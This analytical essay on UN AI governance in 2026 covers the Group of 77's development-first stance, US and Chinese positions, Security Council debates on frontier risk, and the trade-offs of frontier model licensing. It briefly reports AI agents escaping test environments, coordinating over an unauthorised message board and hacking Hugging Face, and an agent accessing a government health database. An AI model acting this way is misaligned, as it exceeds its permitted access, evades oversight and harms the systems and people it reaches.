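Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He had been blunter in New Delhi that February, when he said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

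According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Trump administration expects international regulation to slow innovation and give China more influence. It would rather have other countries adopt American technology and standards.

Kratsios's objection fits the two UN bodies poorly, because the Panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue is not a negotiation, so neither can regulate an American company. His worry about drift is better founded. In 2025 the Group asked for a government track that would discuss "governance standard-setting", which would take the Dialogue beyond an exchange of views.

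Some members of the Group also work with Washington, and evidently do not think they have to choose between the United States and the UN. Tanner and colleagues report that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, at its summit in June 2026. Costa Rica had co-facilitated resolution 79/325, and El Salvador was about to co-chair the Geneva meeting.

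### Civil society and human rights

Rights organisations have a different complaint, that a forum run by states protects states. GPD warned in June 2025 that a "purely state-led selection process" would make the Panel less inclusive and transparent, and wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated only by governments. Under the Group's two-track plan, a government that uses AI to watch its critics would have helped to shape policy, while those critics gave "technical and ethical" advice in a separate track. The Group did not mention human rights in its January, February, March or August statements.

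The Group could reply that "stakeholders" include companies richer than most of its members, and that an open forum favours whoever can send the most lobbyists. That is a good reason to limit the influence of companies, but not to restrict the participation of a human rights group from Nairobi or Dhaka. The Assembly in any case chose a mixed plenary with a segment for governments and put human rights on the list of topics.

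State control would probably also have changed what the Dialogue discussed. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group in the consultations to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The respondents chose to take part and may not be typical, but governments do not necessarily share their citizens' priorities.

The two agendas are compatible in principle. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* describes a statement from advisers to a coalition of 41 governments. The advisers want human rights to guide all AI governance and also call for more investment in capacity-building and for cooperation among developing countries.

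### Whether a forum without binding powers matters

Aneja and Gupta welcome the wider participation in Geneva but point out that the UN has no authority to turn the Dialogue into enforceable commitments. They add that many of the harms discussed were already well documented, so more discussion may not help. CSIS doubts that the Dialogue can matter much in the near term without the United States, which sent only a working-level official to Geneva.

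A treaty would not solve this problem, because it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States would almost certainly stay out. Reports and meetings can still have effects. The IPCC cannot compel anyone either, but governments rely on its findings when they negotiate climate agreements. A country without its own AI safety institute now gets a free yearly scientific assessment. Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, although the American government stayed away.

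These benefits are limited to information and attention. They do little to meet the Group's main requests, because a summary by two co-chairs cannot make a donor pay or a company share its technology. At the launch, the Group of 77 asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes", which the Dialogue's design makes unlikely unless governments or companies volunteer them.

### China as partner and AI power

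China has offered more than most countries. It and Zambia lead a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, an informal circle of UN member states. By May 2026 the circle had held four open meetings and three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives, according to *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026). Fu said that AI must not become "a game of the rich countries". In July President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. Spread evenly over the Group of 77, that is about 37 places per member, or seven a year, which is useful for training officials but far too few to build a national industry.

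China and the Group both want a strong UN role and fewer restrictions on technology. But China also sells AI, and this shows in how it describes sovereignty. At the Geneva Dialogue, its ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). A country could have that right and still import all its AI, whereas the Group wants its members to be able to build their own.

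Jia also called the UN the "main channel" for this work. Ten days later, on 16 July, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is not part of the UN. The signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

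WAICO's members are formally equal. According to *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a commentary by Sytnik (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, each has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. China therefore cannot outvote the others. But Sytnik asks whether the organisation will turn the Global South's numbers into technological strength or simply extend Chinese influence. The second outcome seems more likely at first, since the headquarters are in Shanghai and no other founder comes close to China in AI.

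Some of WAICO's founders are probably joining to keep their options open. In *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, Silva (2026) interprets Brazil's membership as a hedge between China and the United States. Brazil had been a guest of the G7 only a month earlier. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues dismissed WAICO as a public relations exercise without clear commitments. They thought China had done more to build other countries' AI capacity by publishing open models than through diplomacy.

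China and members of the Group made up at most 26 of the 29 original signatories, so more than four fifths of the Group had not signed. By November, China had ratified the agreement and its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026). Even if all the newcomers belong to the Group, most of its members are still outside WAICO, whereas all of them can attend the Dialogue.

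## Development first or frontier risk first

Once governments have a forum, they have to decide what it should deal with first. At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, the Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". In September the heads of two leading AI companies asked the Security Council to help keep AI under human control. These positions could both be right, and how far they conflict depends on what a government means by putting development first.

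### Four claims about frontier risk

A diplomat who resists an agenda built around frontier risk may be making any of four claims:

1. The risk is not real.
2. The risk is real, but exclusion from AI is more urgent.
3. The risk is real, but a few companies and governments must not manage it on everyone's behalf.
4. Safety rules can act as a barrier to entry that keeps newcomers out.

Only someone who thinks the risk isn't real has reason to reject safety rules altogether. People who fear a catastrophe can still worry about barriers to entry, because that worry is about how governments write the rules.

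| Claim | Closest wording in the Group's 2026 statements | Does the Group support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is not real | None (AI brings "profound risks") | No |
| Exclusion is more urgent | AI is "first and foremost" a development issue | By implication |
| The few must not manage the risk | An approach that excludes most of the world's population is not "acceptable" | Yes, but without naming frontier risk |
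| Safety rules can be a barrier | Standards that "many countries may lack the capacity to implement" | Yes |

The Group did not mention catastrophic risk or loss of human control in any of its five statements on the Dialogue between January and July 2026. The obvious occasion to do so was 13 May, when delegations discussed the clusters of topics on safe AI and human rights. The Group did discuss safety that day, asking for transparency, accountable companies and human oversight of AI, above all where a system affects people's "rights and well-being". This seems closer to having an official check an automated decision on a welfare claim than to having an engineer keep control of a frontier model.

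Five days earlier, the Group of 77 had said that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with "systemic risks". The phrase might cover severe harms, but the examples that followed were discrimination, bias and exclusion. In April the group had listed subjects it found missing from the draft agenda, including finance, jobs and the environmental impact of data centres. The list did not include frontier risk, but this is weak evidence of its priorities because the agenda already had a cluster on safe AI.

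The Group has not said outright that exclusion matters more than frontier risk. When the G77 ministers reaffirmed in their 2024 declaration that eradicating poverty "remains the greatest global challenge", they were repeating almost word for word what governments had agreed in the 2030 Agenda in 2015, not comparing poverty with AI.

### What the consultations measured

Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva meeting; most other groups put safety first. The consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

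This split is less dramatic than it seems, because respondents could select up to four of seven themes and did not have to choose between safety and capacity-building. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich economies, reproduced the question in its submission. If everyone selected four themes, the average theme would have the support of 57% of respondents, and a small difference could decide which came first. The ITU did not give the counts.

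The question was also about priorities for action "by your entity", so a ministry that runs training programmes could reasonably select capacity-building even if it thought loss of control was the greater danger.

The "governments" category is also wider than the Group, since any state could reply. Some organisations that share the Group's economic complaints chose safety too. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) includes safe AI among its priorities and cites growing scientific evidence of harm. More than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa, so non-government respondents' preference for safety was probably not confined to rich countries.

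### The co-chairs' summary and the Panel's warnings

El Salvador and Estonia published their summary of the Dialogue on 8 September. It has 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN Innovation Network reproduces the four areas in which the co-chairs saw governments and others starting to agree:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity.
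- Divides in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Development dominates two of the four areas on this list. Frontier risk has no area of its own, although delegations had spent a whole session on safe AI. However, the co-chairs were recording agreement, and many governments can worry about a subject without agreeing on what to do about it. Child protection is much easier to agree on than limits on the most capable models.

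The Scientific Panel had described severe risks to delegations in its preliminary report. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, the Panel found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The Panel also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. In Geneva, Uruguay quoted the Panel's findings on the concentration of computing power and expertise but not those on control.

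### The September meetings in New York

Events soon made frontier risk harder to leave out. In September, as the General Assembly opened its new session, the Panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environments in July. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

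That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier", or slow development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea without working out the details. It also quotes Nighat Dad, a digital rights lawyer from Pakistan, who said that only a few AI companies and their host governments control "the brakes".

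AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Debate, the annual series of speeches by national leaders. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it.

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI models. They want testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a study of whether to create an international institution. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) cites the Norwegian government's figure of 22 leaders in support at the launch. It does not name them or attribute support to any of the eight Group members whose positions it describes. Even if all 22 led Group members, the leaders of the other 112 members were not among the supporters at the launch.

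Two days later, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

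Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common tests for loss of control. OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

The speakers who feared frontier risk shared one of the Group's main complaints. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman both said no single company or country should hold the power of AI. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought the biggest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few countries and the rest of the world. Although he had more reason than most to fear autonomous agents, he warned against fear-based accounts of AI and recommended open-source tools to spread capability.

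### Where the Group's members differ

That week, US President Trump, whose country is not in the Group, dismissed concerns about AI as a "hoax", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

Among the G77's members, Nigeria came closest to dismissing the danger of AI. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." But he also acknowledged that AI could be used "to wage war", so Nigeria was objecting to policy based on fear rather than denying the danger.

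Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI in advance and promised limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. He based his argument on the freedom to innovate rather than on inequality between countries. His position conflicts with the Group's joint view that voluntary approaches are not enough.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its AI ecosystem by developing its own models. That right is compatible with safety rules, but not with rules that would let only today's AI leaders develop frontier models.

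Pakistan gave the fullest answer to the calls for pacing. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must stay in control of AI systems and limit how fast their capabilities grow, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he argued that if a few countries decide the pace while restrictions hold others back, existing divides will widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. He also argued that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, a handful of companies or governments should not decide how to manage them.

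The Democratic Republic of Congo and Barbados concentrated on who writes the rules. Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed the proposed capacity-building fund and linked AI to critical minerals such as cobalt. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that since AI will affect every state, every state must have the opportunity to shape the rules. These positions are compatible with concern about frontier risk, and Mottley's argument may even get stronger as the danger grows.

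### Can development come first?

The main arguments for putting development first are that the harm from underdevelopment is certain and that developing countries have more influence over it than over frontier risk. Poor schools and clinics are harming people now, and AI could help improve them. Dunya News reports that the IMF estimates AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right conditions. A minister in Kinshasa can also do far more about training and electricity at home than about safety at a laboratory in California.

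The main objection to putting development first is that catastrophic harm crosses borders. Bengio told the Council that individual countries cannot contain frontier risks. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, so governments are exposed to AI systems built abroad. An engineered pandemic would do far more damage. As a rough illustration, if a disaster that would halve Sub-Saharan Africa's output had more than about a 7% chance of happening over the decade, the expected loss would outweigh the gain the IMF projects. Estimates of the real probability vary enormously, but the risk can matter to a government even if a catastrophe is far from certain.

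States with weak defences may suffer most. A ministry with few security engineers will take longer to notice an intrusion and repair the damage, and a country with few hospital beds would probably lose more of its people in a pandemic. This argument is more convincing for biological attacks than for cyberattacks, because the poorest countries have fewer digital systems to attack.

Guterres expected his proposed fund to take at least two years to bring a group of countries up to a basic level of skills and compute. If the Panel's doubling rate continued over that time, the capacity of AI agents on software tasks would grow 11-fold to 64-fold, and governments that waited to reach that basic level before turning to frontier risk would face much more capable systems.

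The Group's best reply is that building the capacity to test and defend systems is itself safety work. At the Geneva session on safe AI, which Costa Rica co-chaired, the country's representative pointed out that models often perform less safely in languages with little digital data, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Testers in Dhaka or Accra could find failures that the developer missed, and fixing them would protect users elsewhere too. A team of 20 such testers at $50,000 each would cost $1 million a year, less than a fifth of the $5.6 million a year each member would get from an equal split of the proposed fund.

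Some experts go further and say that countries cannot effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times*. That claim seems too strong, because a regulator whose staff can test imported models does not need a national frontier developer.

This reply also applies to only part of what the Group wants. Cheap computing time for start-ups may help growth, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe, and spreading the ability to build powerful systems could even make misuse easier.

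A second reply is that equal participation can make safety rules more effective as well as fairer, though negotiating with every country takes longer. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the same session that developers may move to countries with weaker oversight if rules differ too much. A government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it against a company that offers to build a data centre.

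Development first is easier to defend as a way to divide work between countries than as a reason to put off dealing with frontier risk. Poorer states can reasonably spend most of their own money on schools, clinics and regulators while pressing the countries that host frontier developers to control those companies. But the Group gains little by leaving frontier risk out of its joint statements. It could ask for prompt warnings of serious incidents and free access to test results without giving up any demand for money or skills. Altman and Amodei both proposed ways of notifying governments about incidents, so their companies would find it awkward to refuse such a request.

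### A licence to train frontier models

Licensing is a good test of Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, at the Security Council, Bengio called for frontier AI licensing. Governments could, for example, agree that only licensed developers may train models above a certain amount of computing power, and make strong security, outside testing and incident reports conditions of a licence. Ghana, a member of the Group, has no frontier developer.

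Ghana would gain some protection from accidents and misuse, and foreign companies would pay for most of it. Ghana would give up almost nothing it can do today. An equal share of the proposed fund would buy about 640 chips, and a Ghanaian project using all of them would still be well below a sensible limit.

The drawbacks would come later. With fewer developers competing, prices could rise, and a future West African company might be unable to afford a licence. Ghana could also lose access to new open models. Nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, so a licensing authority might well forbid developers to publish the most capable ones. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice that many countries face between proprietary American systems and open Chinese ones. A ban would remove the open option, which gives Ghana the most control.

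Whether the rule keeps Ghana safe or keeps it out therefore depends on the details:

| Feature of the rule | Version that serves Ghana | Version that shuts it out |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Covers only the largest training runs | Also covers models adapted to local languages |
| Licensing authority | Applies criteria that all states helped to write | Answers only to the governments of leading AI powers |
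| Cost of a licence | Lower fees and shared testing facilities for newcomers | Fees and tests that only giant companies can afford |
| Open models | Developers may publish those that pass safety tests | A ban on publishing any of them |
| Safety information | All governments receive incident warnings and test results | Only host governments receive them |

Costa Rica's proposals in Geneva would help with several of these features. Its representative suggested compatible incident reporting, multilingual testing and steps towards mutual recognition of certificates, which would let one country accept another's tests. But Ghana would need skilled negotiators to get such terms. Chatham House points out that countries without their own AI capabilities are also less able to shape standards.

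If the terms were good, Ghana should probably accept the rule. India would have more to lose, because it wants to develop its own models and has companies that might later need a licence. China already has frontier developers and could expect to license them itself, so it might gain from a rule that kept out newcomers. These differences would make it hard to agree on a joint position on licensing, and they may be one reason the Group says so little about frontier risk.

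The Group may not have to settle the matter soon. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government access to frontier models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A licensing agreement without the United States would leave out many of the developers it most needs to cover.
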